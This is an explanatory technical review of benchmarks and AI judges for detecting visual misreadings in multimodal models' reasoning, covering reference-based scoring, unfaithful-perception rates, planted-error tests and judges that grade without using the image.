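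The benchmark tests models that can zoom in by cropping the image. A crop passes if it contains more than half of the evidence box, or if more than half of the crop lies inside the box, so even a crop of the entire image would pass. The test also checks where the model looked without checking what it reported. Mini-o3, a 2025 model, found the evidence but answered wrongly on 28% of the reasoning questions. The box can't show whether the model misread the detail or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

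A model may read an image correctly even when its crop fails. Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) answered 17% of the reasoning questions correctly without a passing crop, and Li and colleagues call these answers ungrounded. But o3 (2025), tested without tools, got 69% of the same multiple-choice questions right. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but o3 may have read some of the details from the full image.

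*VER-Bench* (2025) pairs boxes with written clues that can be compared with what a solver reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) drafted the clues, and experts checked each one against the image and removed any that weren't there. This protects against false clues, but a detail the model never drafted could still be missing.

### Where SpatialChain's judge and people disagree

A scene graph, a structured record of the objects in a picture, their attributes and the relations between them (such as "left of" or "behind"), comes closer to a full description. The benchmark *SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira et al., October 2026) takes its scene graphs from GQA, an existing collection of questions about photographs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) judges each solution from the scene graph and the correct answer, without the image. It gives a faithfulness score of 1 if the scene graph supports the reasoning, 0.5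 if some step has weak or missing support, and 0 if the reasoning contains an invented detail or a contradiction.

To validate the judge, six people scored 198 solutions, two per solution. They used the judge's scoring guide but looked at the image instead of the scene graph. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 when two raters put the solutions in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

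| Score | Two people | Judge and one person | Judge and the people's consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.679 |
| Faithfulness of the reasoning | 0.443 | 0.488 | 0.574 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 0.416 | 0.551 | 0.643 |

Sousa and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as any rater could. That seems fair, but the people agreed with each other only moderately. The result shows that faithfulness is hard to score consistently, but not how many misreadings the judge catches.

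In 56 of the 198 cases (28%), the judge gave a low faithfulness score and people gave a high one. The usual rate may be lower, because the sample deliberately included many solutions with scores near 0.5. These 56 solutions were about as long as those the judge scored highly, with a median of 104 words against 105, but they mentioned fewer spatial relations, 7.7 against 10.4. Sousa and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the raters' different evidence. The judge marks down a solution that reaches the right answer without going through the relations in the scene graph, while a person who looks at the picture finds the same solution reasonable.

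On this account, many of the low scores reflect missing steps rather than false ones. The benchmark's main measure, the "shortcut rate", has the same problem. It is the share of correct answers whose reasoning scores 0.5 or less for faithfulness. For GLM-4.1-9B (2025), the rate is 45.3%, but only 0.3% of its correct answers score 0.4 or less. Seven of the nine models tested are below 3% at this stricter cutoff, so for most of them a high shortcut rate mainly indicates reasoning that gives the answer little support. The other two, both InternVL3.5 models from 2025, are at 14.2% and 29.6% and seem to have invented or contradicted more facts.

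The shortcut rate also depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.6 (2026) as the judge, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate rose from 26.0% to 58.8%. The two judges ranked the nine models in a similar order (correlation 0.88), so the measure is better suited to comparing models than to counting misreadings.

### Errors in the reference and the cost of avoiding them

If the reference gives B as 60, the judge will accept the misreading and reject a correct "B is 50". It will make the same error on every solution it checks, so running more solvers or judges with the same reference won't average the error out.

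References are more reliable for some facts than for others. *ChartGalaxy++*, a chart dataset from November 2026, reports the errors its reviewers counted before correcting them. They found errors in 27 of 21,856 pieces of chart text that contain numbers, or 0.12%. Errors in describing what an element is or does were about 25 times as common, at 3,053 of 99,010, or 3.1%. In one chart, the annotations labeled 98 decorative dots as data points. The 0.12% rate applies to numbers printed on the chart, and values estimated from the height of a bar are likely to be less reliable.

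EvoChart and ChartQAPro had no original data tables, so a model produced the tables used to check them. Sinha and colleagues compared these tables with human annotations on 200 charts. Agreement was high overall (kappa 0.97) but slightly lower (0.91) on the 48 charts whose values had to be estimated from the axes.

A reference can also be accurate and still point to the wrong evidence. *ChartREG++* (2026) found two problems in an existing test set that marks the parts of a chart needed for each answer. In some line charts, the marks weren't on the points the question was about. Some questions also relied on information that wasn't in the chart, such as Welsh GDP.

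SpatialChain's written reference chains were checked less strictly than its scene graphs. Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) wrote each chain from a scene graph, and Sousa and colleagues kept the chain if its final answer was right. Nearly all of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a chain with a false step can easily reach the right answer. These errors don't affect the judge, which uses the scene graph, but they can affect models trained on the chains. The scene graphs may also contain errors, since people annotated them by hand.

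More careful checking takes more work, which helps explain why the hand-made benchmarks are small. Wang and Zhang found that designing problems by hand took a lot of time and that GPT-4's attempts weren't logical enough to use directly. Their annotators took ideas from those attempts, and two other people then checked each problem. The final set has 390 problems. SpatialChain has 28,350 training examples, but it could reuse existing scene graphs.

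Automatic annotation also works best on the simplest questions. *RefChartQA* (2025) used an automatic process to mark the chart elements that support each answer. The process succeeded for 82.7% of machine-written questions but only 39.7% of human-written ones. Two people who reviewed a sample of the results agreed on 93.45% of them. Some questions, especially human-written ones, had more than one valid set of marks.

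## Checking steps against the image alone

A judge that looks at the image can check claims that no reference covers, such as "C is 35" and "each gridline is worth 10" in the bar chart. It can also accept a solution that divides 50 by 40 instead of calculating the rise, because it isn't tied to a particular method. Nobody has to write a reference for each new image. Uppaal and colleagues add that such a judge needs no training data, so it may generalise better than a detector trained for one kind of task.

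These are strong reasons to use a reference-free judge, especially as most images have no reference, provided that the judge reads images well enough.

### How the judge labels a solution

In their December 2025 paper, Uppaal and colleagues give the judge the image, the question and the solver's reasoning. A single prompt asks it to do the following:

1. Describe the image briefly.
2. Split the reasoning into sentences.
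3. Label each sentence as perception or as reasoning (their term for an inference step).
4. Label each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the image.

The prompt tells the judge not to grade the final answer. For the bar chart, "A is 40" should come out as faithful and "B is 60" as unfaithful, while the rise and the growth are reasoning and get no second label. The labels give the unfaithful perception rate (UPR):

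UPR = unfaithful perception sentences ÷ all perception sentences

The bar-chart solution has a UPR of 1/2. Steps that are wrong only because they rely on the misreading don't affect the rate. Under the MME-CoT rules, the same misreading makes three steps wrong. Uppaal and colleagues calculate the UPR over a whole dataset, so a long solution counts for more than a short one.

The rate also depends on what counts as perception. Suppose the solver writes "since B is 60, the rise is 20" as its third step. If the judge counts this as a perception sentence, two of the three perception sentences are unfaithful and the UPR rises to 2/3. *PDCR* (2026), which presents a training method for visual reasoning, does not count a step as perception if it only repeats visual details from earlier steps. Under this narrower definition, the UPR would stay at 1/2.

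### What the human check measured

To compare the judge with people, Uppaal and colleagues took 300 questions from MMEvalPro, a benchmark of university subjects, school science and visual mathematics. ThinkLite-VL, a small 2025 model, wrote the solutions, and two of the paper's authors annotated them. The table shows the intraclass correlation (ICC) between each judge and the annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean the ratings are unrelated.

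| Judge | Step type | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (2024) | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Uppaal and colleagues call values above 0.6 acceptable, citing a guideline by Koo and Li. According to *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, which uses the same guideline, 0.5 to 0.75 is "moderate" and above 0.9 is "excellent". By that standard, Claude 4 Sonnet is excellent at telling perception from reasoning but only moderate at recognising misreadings.

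Describing the image first raised Claude 4 Sonnet's faithfulness score slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69. When the model also had to justify each label, the score fell to 0.65, perhaps because the task became too complex. Describing the image raised the score from 0.48 to 0.56 on school science but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.70 on university subjects. A brief description written by the model may also omit the fact in question, such as the height of B.

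The appendix shows that the ICC compares the judge's and annotators' counts of perception sentences and unfaithful sentences in each solution, not their labels for individual sentences. If the judge wrongly flags "A is 40" and wrongly passes "B is 60", its count of one unfaithful sentence still matches the annotators' count.

A made-up example shows how far the ICC can be from a detection rate. Suppose there are four solutions with six perception steps each, and people find 0, 0, 1 and 3 misreadings in them. Three judges check the same solutions:

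| Judge | Flags per solution | What it flags | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 0, 1, 3 | Four correct steps | 0% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Y | 1, 1, 2, 4 | All four misreadings and four correct steps | 100% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Z | 1, 0, 1, 2 | Three misreadings and one correct step | 75% | 5% | 0.75 |

For a judge and one person, the formula for this type of ICC is:

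ICC = (B − E) ÷ (B + E)

B measures how much the counts vary between solutions. E measures how much the two raters disagree once any constant difference between them is subtracted. For judge Z, B is 7/3 and E is 1/3, which gives a score of 0.75. Judge X gets a perfect score even though it finds no misreadings.

Judge Y always flags exactly one step too many, but it also gets a perfect score because this "consistency" form of the ICC ignores constant differences. An "absolute agreement" form would give it 0.80. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise calculating both, since a consistency value higher than the agreement value is a sign of systematic bias. Uppaal and colleagues report only ICC(3,1), which normally measures consistency.

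A real judge is unlikely to be as extreme as judge X, and one whose counts match people's has probably flagged many of the right sentences. But an ICC of 0.69 is compatible with a wide range of detection rates. The high scores for step type may also partly reflect solution length. Solutions averaged 5.7 sentences, and the longest had 17. A judge that labels a steady share of sentences as perception will give higher counts to longer solutions, as people do.

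The judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, may miss some misreadings. On average, the annotators marked about 0.6 of every 3.3 perception sentences as unfaithful, or 18%. The judge flagged 13.4% of the same solver's perception sentences on the perception questions of the same benchmark. But the two sets of questions were different, so the gap could have another cause.

### Benchmarks that label every step

Measuring a detection rate requires human labels for individual steps. *VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark with such labels, has 1,645 answers and 5,604 labelled steps. Judges had to assess each answer and each of its steps, and explain any errors. On a combined scale out of 100, the best model, GPT-4o (2024), scored 52.4 and trained people scored 86.5.

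GPT-4o scored lower on perception tasks (46.8) than on reasoning tasks (55.7), while people did slightly better on perception than on reasoning. All the models marked too few steps as wrong overall, but after an early error they too often marked the later steps as wrong too.

Wu and colleagues improved the results with a method called LookBack. The judge turns each claim in a step into a question, such as "Is B at 60?", and answers it from the image before deciding whether the step is correct. This raised GPT-4o's score on perception tasks from 46.8 to 54.2. The questions are about the claims the solver made, unlike a general description.

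VisualProcessBench followed in March 2025, with longer solutions that average 9.4 steps. In *VisualPRM*, Wang and colleagues built it from questions in five other benchmarks, mostly mathematical ones, and solutions from four 2024 models. Of the 26,950 steps, annotators labelled 16,585 as correct, 7,691 as incorrect and 2,674 as neutral. Neutral steps, which contain no reasoning or add no information, don't count towards the score.

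The judge has to find every wrong step, whereas earlier benchmarks for text asked only for the first one.

Thirteen people labelled the steps in three days, at about $37 per person per day. That comes to roughly $1,440, or five cents a step, so labelling a test set by hand can be quite cheap. But human labels apply only to the solutions that people have read, so each time a model writes thousands of new solutions, people would have to label those too.

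Unlike the judges, the annotators also had the correct answer, so they could work backwards from it to find a misreading. This should make the labels more reliable, but it also means the judges have a harder task. Wang and colleagues don't report how well people do without the answer, so it's unclear how high a judge could reasonably score.

These are some of the original results:

| Judge | Macro-F1 |
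|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-7B (2024) | 44.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B (2024) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 51.0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B (2024) | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 60.5 |
| VisualPRM (2025), trained to score steps | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | 62.3 |

A judge that approved every step would score 40.6. Most open models did little better than guessing and, like InternVL2.5-8B, tended to approve most steps. VisualPRM has only 8 billion parameters but scored about as well as the best commercial model tested, so training helped a lot.

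Small differences between scores may not mean much. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang and colleagues retested two of the same judges in March 2026. GPT-4o mini scored 53.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 57.2, three to four points lower than before. A different prompt may explain this. Without added facts, the best judge in their test was Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), at 67.1.

They also sorted the benchmark's wrong steps by cause, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and human reviewers, and found that visual misinterpretation was the most common. The scores therefore depend heavily on catching misreadings.

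### Right answers from misread images

A model can misread an image and still answer correctly, so checking answers does not catch every misreading. Uppaal and colleagues argue that answer accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness. They tested four small models from 2025 on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about visual details. OpenVLThinker was the most accurate (50.7%) but had the highest UPR (11.8%), while MM-Eureka was the least accurate (30.7%) but had the lowest UPR (6.9%). Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the UPR here relies on Claude 4 Sonnet's labels.

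Human labels support the same point more directly. In VISCO, 179 of the 1,143 correct answers (16%) had at least one wrong step. The wrong steps include logical errors as well as misreadings.

A correct answer is still some evidence that the steps read the image correctly, but it isn't reliable. *Trace, Verify, and Correct* (2026) examined solutions by InternVL3.5-8B (2025) to questions about real-world scenes. The answer was right in 51.1% of solutions when the image supported every spatial claim, and in 34.4% when it contradicted at least one.

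*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) describes accuracy and reasoning quality as "largely orthogonal", which seems too strong given that 17-point gap. It also reports that solutions with a sound method but misread visual data are more common than solutions with perfect reasoning. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), which asks models to reason about pairs of images with several differences, shows a related gap. On this benchmark, GLM-4.5V (2025) scored 92.5% for overall perception but 58.3% for the faithfulness of its reasoning.

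Some misreadings don't affect the answer, as when the question is only whether B is taller than A. Uppaal and colleagues instead emphasise the possibility that the model reaches its answer some other way and then writes the steps to justify it. Their examples don't show which explanation is more common.

Either way, the misreading can persist through training. *PaLMR* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the correct answer through a false visual claim still receives the full reward.

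### Rewriting the flagged steps

Uppaal and colleagues also used a judge to correct solutions while the solver was writing them. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looks for the first unfaithful sentence and returns it to the solver with a message that it describes the image incorrectly. The solver has up to three attempts to rewrite the sentence before continuing. In the bar chart, the solver would replace "B is 60" with "B is 50" and then recalculate the rise and the growth rate.

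The prompt for this task tells Claude to ignore visual errors that don't matter to the question. Under that instruction, "C is 35" would pass, but it would count as unfaithful under the prompt used to measure the UPR.

| Solver and dataset | UPR before | UPR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0% | 7.9% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
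| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2% | 1.4% | 41.3% | 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9% | 3.1% | 30.7% | 37.3% |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8% | 2.3% | 50.7% | 47.7% |

One Claude model chose the sentences to rewrite, and another measured the resulting drop in UPR. The two models agreed closely in a separate test, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an F1 of 97.8 on unfaithful steps when Claude 4 Sonnet's labels were treated as the truth. This doesn't show that either model agrees with people, and a misreading that both accept would stay in the solution without raising the UPR.

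The accuracy figures are better evidence because the correct answers come from the datasets. Accuracy rose in five of the six tests, though the gain for Ocean-R1 was a single question. Some of the improvement may come from the hint itself, because telling a solver that its description is wrong can give away the answer when a question has only two options.

A lower UPR doesn't guarantee better answers. OpenVLThinker's accuracy fell by three points. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B replaced Claude as the detector for ThinkLite-VL on MMVP, the UPR fell to 2.1%, nearly as low as with Claude, but accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 32.0%.

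Letting the solver check itself worked much less well. With ThinkLite-VL as its own detector, the UPR fell only from 8.4% to 6.5%. Uppaal and colleagues explain that models are overconfident about their own output and often repeat a false claim instead of flagging it. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) tests this by inserting a false sentence into a model's own reasoning, such as one about the colour of a bathroom's walls. Models often keep the false claim even with the image available.

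Even with Claude as an outside judge, 2,217 of the 5,532 flagged sentences (40%) never passed. The solvers fixed 2,096 (38%) at the first attempt and another 1,219 at the second or third. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the solvers lacked the visual knowledge to describe the remaining details correctly. Some of the rejected sentences may also have been right. If the judge misreads the bar as 60, it will keep rejecting "B is 50" however often the solver rechecks the chart.

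## How often judges catch a planted misreading

To test a judge with planted errors, researchers take a correct solution, change one visual fact in it and check whether the judge flags the change. Because they know where the error is, no one has to look at the image to find out whether the judge or the solver misread it, as someone must when a judge rejects a sentence the solver wrote. Researchers can also plant a logical error instead of a misreading, or plant both.

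An editor, usually a language model, plants the bar-chart misreading in a correct solution by changing B from 50 to 60 and updating the steps that depend on it, so the rise becomes 20 and the growth 50%.

### Edits that give themselves away

If the editor changes the height of B but leaves the rise unchanged, the solution claims that A is 40, B is 60 and the rise is 10. A judge can reject this without seeing the chart, because 60 − 40 is not 10. It would then get credit for catching a misreading, although it only checked the subtraction.

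Updating the later steps removes the contradiction but makes the final answer wrong, which can also reveal the error. The judge may remember the question from its training data, or 50% may not be one of the answer options.

| Edit | Final answer | What could reveal the error, apart from the chart |
|---|---|---|
| B becomes 60, later steps updated | Wrong | Knowing or guessing the right answer |
| B becomes 60, later steps unchanged | Right | The rise doesn't fit the two heights |
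| C becomes 35, and no step uses C | Right | Nothing |

The third edit leaves no clue in the text, but it tests only facts that don't matter to the answer. Some questions allow a better edit. If the question is only whether B is taller than A, the false height of 60 leaves the answer correct and doesn't contradict the text.

In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) had their editing model keep the final answer right. One of their published examples contradicts itself. The question shows a family tree and asks how a disease is inherited. In the correct solution, person 4 is an affected daughter. The editing model changed her to a son but left the later analysis as it was, including two sentences that rule out a type of inheritance because person 4 is female. A judge could spot the contradiction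 without looking at the family tree. The model's note on the edit nevertheless described the rest of the analysis as consistent.

Running the judge without the image can uncover clues to the error in the wording. If the judge still prefers the clean solution well over half the time, the wording reveals which solution contains the error.

### Altering the perception but not the reasoning

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three versions of the same response: a correct one, one with only the perception altered, and one with both perception and reasoning altered. For the bar chart, the three could look like this:

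| Correct | Only perception altered | Perception and reasoning altered |
|---|---|---|
| A is 40 | A is 40 | A is 40 |
| B is 50 | B is 60 | B is 60 |
| 50 − 40 = 10 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 60 − 40 = 30 |
| 10 / 40 = 25% | 20 / 40 = 50% | 30 / 40 = 75% |

To make the second version, a model rewrites the correct response with a different colour, count or position, while keeping the wording fluent and the logic intact. For the third, it also damages the reasoning. Park and colleagues rely on models being better at writing subtle visual errors than at finding them. That seems reasonable, since the model only has to contradict a sentence already given as correct. An automatic check compares each rewritten response's answer with the reference answer and discards rewrites that failed to change the intended fact. The final answer therefore seems to change along with the misreading, as in the table.

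They made about 3,000 sets of responses in this way to train their own judge. To test judges, they made similar comparisons from an older benchmark of 14 tasks, which range from photographs to charts and mathematics. A judge makes an error if it scores the altered response at least as high as the correct one.

The existing judges preferred the correct response with an accuracy above 0.8 when both perception and reasoning were altered, but their accuracy fell by more than 10% when only perception was altered. The first result is weak evidence of how well they read images. In the right-hand column above, a judge can reject the altered version on arithmetic alone, because 60 − 40 = 30 is wrong whatever the chart shows.

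### Two ways to miss a misreading

A judge that approves "B is 60" may have misread the bar, or it may be able to read the bar correctly and still accept the response. To separate the two, Park and colleagues also asked the judge a direct question about the image. When the judge failed to prefer the correct response, they attributed the error to weak perception if the judge also got the question wrong, and called the error response anchoring if the judge answered the question correctly.

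| Judge | Preferred the correct response | Error, and wrong when asked directly | Error, but right when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B (2025) | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

More than half of each judge's errors were of the second kind. Flex-Judge, a model trained specifically to judge, made a third fewer errors of the first kind than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 14% fewer of the second. These figures suggest that a judge that read images more accurately would still miss many misreadings.

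"Response anchoring" may be too strong a term, though. The direct question tests whether the judge can read the fact, not whether it did so while judging. "How tall is B?" directs the judge to bar B, but a judge grading a whole solution may never check that bar. Lucky guesses also inflate the second group, because a judge that can't see the answer but guesses it correctly is counted as having read the image.

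Whichever explanation is right, the two kinds of error need different remedies. If the judge can read the bar correctly when asked, turning each claim into a question before grading, as LookBack does, may help. If it misreads the bar even when asked, more questions won't help much, and it needs better vision or a written reference. The proportion of each error may differ in larger models, since both of these judges have only about 7 billion parameters.

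### Misreadings that leave the answer right

M-JudgeBench (Chen and colleagues, March 2026) has 3,712 pairs of responses. In 738 of them, both responses reach the right answer but one contains a planted error. The published percentages imply that 248 of these errors are visual, 238 are logical and 252 are incidental, such as a misspelling or two swapped digits. Chen and colleagues used fairly easy questions that several models answered correctly, and planted the errors by telling a model to make one small change that people would hardly notice.

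The judge sees the clean and edited responses together and picks the better one, so guessing scores 50%. The last column of the table shows scores on a different task in the same benchmark, where one model wrote both responses with no planted misreading and one response reached a wrong answer.

| Judge | Planted visual error | Planted logical error | Natural wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 99.2% | 97.5% | 73.6% |
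| GLM-4.5V, thinking (2025) | 97.6% | 99.6% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5, thinking (2025) | 96.8% | 97.5% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 90.3% | 97.1% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 90.3% | 95.4% | 57.7% |
| R1-Reward (2025), trained to judge | 79.8% | 79.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 54.8% | 58.4% | 46.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (2024) | 53.6% | 57.1% | 46.3% |

Of the 20 judges tested, 18 did worse on visual errors than on logical ones, though typically by only about three points. The two categories also overlap. In one published "logical" error, the edited response describes the outer membrane of a pictured mitochondrion as slightly folded inward and the inner folds as parallel and unbranched. Both claims are about what the picture shows, so a judge would need to look at it to refute them.

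Even a high score in this test can hide a fair number of missed errors, because a judge that notices nothing still picks the right response half the time. If a judge notices a share d of the errors and guesses on the rest, then:

Accuracy = d + (1 − d) ÷ 2

d = 2 × accuracy − 1

GPT-4o's accuracy of 90.3% on visual errors means that it detected about 81% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected about 98%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B only about 10%, which is not clearly better than guessing.

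Seeing both responses also makes the task easier. If one gives B as 50, the other gives it as 60, and the rest is nearly identical, the difference points the judge to B. A judge that receives a single solution has no such hint. *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) tests judges on individual steps, using 8,163 cases that cover 907 questions and nine types of error. The best multimodal process reward models identified errors with only about 30% accuracy. That figure includes errors other than misreadings, but it is far below most of the side-by-side scores.

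Qwen2.5-VL-7B did much better in Park and colleagues' test (69.5%) than on M-JudgeBench's visual errors (54.8%), even though ties counted against it in Park and colleagues' test. Part of the gap may arise because the final answer stays correct in M-JudgeBench, so the judge can't use it to detect the error. Park and colleagues also prompted the judge to reason before scoring, while Chen and colleagues had general-purpose models give a verdict immediately. Reasoning seems to help, since GLM-4.5V missed 6 of the 248 visual errors with its thinking mode on and 17 with it off.

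### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Every judge in the table did far better on planted errors than on natural wrong answers, except the weakest two, which were close to guessing on both. GPT-4o scored 90.3% on planted misreadings and 54.9% on natural wrong answers. The natural errors also come from harder questions and include mistakes of every kind, so planting may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat 90.3% as the share of a solver's real misreadings that GPT-4o would catch.

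Planted misreadings are probably easier to catch than a solver's own, because an editor plants them by replacing facts that a solver has already read correctly. If a solver could see that B is 50, a judge of similar ability probably can too. A solver's own misreadings tend to involve things that are hard to read, such as a bar that ends between two gridlines, and the judge may have the same difficulty.

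Quality control can widen this difference. For *MMErroR*, released in January 2026, GPT-5 (2025) planted one error in each solution, and 20 experts spent 23 days checking the results. They rejected solutions in which the error was incoherent, had the wrong label or could belong to more than one type. Only 3,929 of 10,000 solutions passed the first round, so using a model's planted errors unchecked is risky. After two more rounds, 3,148 were left. Reviewers then scored these on qualities including how easy the error was to locate, and 1,997 were included in the benchmark. These are reliable test cases, but natural errors may be incoherent, ambiguous or hard to locate.

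The benchmark selects for difficult questions, but it measures difficulty mostly by their wording, such as negations, comparisons and numbers, so the images may still be easy to read. MMErroR also warns that GPT-5 may have left traces of its style in the errors. A judge might learn to recognise that style, particularly if it was trained on data from GPT-5.

Other differences make planted errors harder to catch than natural ones. A natural mistake often leads to others, and a judge that misses the first may notice a later one. MMErroR allows only one error per solution and requires the rest to be sound, so a judge that misses the error has no later one to notice.

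### Tests in which every solution is wrong

MMErroR sorts its errors into four types: 880 knowledge errors (such as a wrong formula), 636 visual perception errors, 247 misunderstandings of the question and 234 reasoning errors. A visual perception error might be reading "1.0" as "10", confusing the heights of two bars or putting a label on the wrong part of a diagram. The steps after the error are supposed to follow correctly. Unlike in M-JudgeBench, the final answer is always wrong.

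In the first test, the judge knows that the solution contains an error and has to name its type. In the second, it can also answer that there is no error. These scores cover all four types, and visual perception errors make up 32% of the samples:

| Judge | Told that there is an error | Allowed to answer "no error" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2025) | 66.65% | 61.39% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 64.30% | 58.54% |
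| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 61.04% | 55.18% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 60.19% | 51.63% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking (2025) | 59.29% | 50.43% |

Human experts scored between 76% and 90% on the first test, and random choice gives 23%. A judge that notices the misread bar but calls it a reasoning error gets no credit in either column, so these judges may have noticed more errors than the scores show.

However, knowing the type of error is useful. In a separate test on 200 samples, Gemini 3 Pro answered 82.5% of the original questions correctly when shown the flawed solution. Pointing out the wrong step raised this to 84.0%, and naming the type of error raised it to 90.5%. Models also answered the original question better when they had named the error type correctly. This fits Jiang and colleagues' view that a model needs to understand a problem to judge other solutions to it.

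Every solution in MMErroR is wrong, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms, as the paper acknowledges. A judge that never answers "no error" would get the same score as in the first test. Gemini 3 Pro would have scored about five points higher if it had never given that answer.

*Where did the Reasoning Go Wrong?* (2025) has a similar limit. In its benchmark of visual puzzles, PRISM-Bench, the judge must find the first wrong step in a solution that contains exactly one error. The judge can therefore pick the most suspicious step without ever deciding whether a solution is sound.

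Researchers who plant errors could measure false alarms with little extra work, because they already have the clean copy of each solution. They would need to show the judge the clean and edited copies one at a time and ask whether each contains a misreading.

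## Do judges that miss an error ignore the image?

Judges sometimes approve a misreading even though they answer correctly when asked about the same fact directly. This may be because they grade mostly on the wording of the answers and hardly use the image. The simplest test is to remove the image and see how much worse they grade.

### Removing the image

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues ran this test in April 2026 on two benchmarks of human preferences. The judge receives a question about an image, along with two answers, and has to pick the answer that people preferred. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 such pairs. VL-RewardBench has 1,247, all chosen because several smaller models made errors on them. Guessing would score 50% on either.

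They define an image reliance score:

Image reliance = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image | With image | Image reliance | VL-RewardBench, without image | With image | Image reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 65.46% | 66.45% | 0.99 | 57.92% | 61.12% | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 64.94% | 66.92% | 1.98 | 53.71% | 56.25% | 2.54 |
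| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B (2024) | 62.46% | 65.28% | 2.82 | 55.44% | 59.46% | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) | 53.32% | 56.21% | 2.89 | 42.63% | 44.76% | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B (2024) | 59.96% | 58.95% | −1.01 | 46.31% | 48.83% | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B (2025) | 65.48% | 65.35% | −0.13 | 54.13% | 56.01% | 1.88 |

Without the image, no judge lost as many as 3 points on the first benchmark or 5 on the second, and two judges did slightly better. Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are "nearly blind" to images.

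### The pull of the more informative answer

In their view, judges favour the more informative answer, meaning the one that goes further beyond a minimal reply. One question asks for a detailed description of a photo of a cat lying on a black laptop. The shorter answer is correct, while the longer one adds details about the cat but calls the laptop silver. Phi-4-multimodal, a small 2025 model, preferred the longer answer, even though it called the laptop black in its own description of the photo.

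To measure this preference, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair of answers without the image and choose the more informative one. People agreed with 91% of its choices in a sample of 100 pairs from one benchmark and 94% in a sample from the other. The researchers then calculated:

Informativeness bias = accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy on pairs where they preferred the less informative one

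These are the results on MLLM-as-a-Judge:

| Judge | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B (2024) | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B (2025) | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal (2025) | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

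When people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o disagreed with them almost three-quarters of the time, which is much worse than guessing. Length explains only part of this. After Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answers to equal length without adding information, GPT-4o's bias was still 44.6 points.

The bias may not come entirely from neglect of the image. Zou and colleagues assume that when people chose the less informative answer, they chose it for its correctness, but people may sometimes choose it because it's more to the point. GPT-4o's figure may also be a little high because GPT-4o itself decided which answers were informative.

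### Why accuracy may hardly change

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, people preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of pairs, so a rule that always picked that answer would score about 68% without using the image. Zou and colleagues (2025) tested eight judges, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.6%. Using the image can't add much to a judge's accuracy on a benchmark like this unless the judge stops favoring informative answers.

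Zou and colleagues' own results also suggest that judges use the image somewhat when it matters. Judges relied on the image more for pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, and removing the image increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points.

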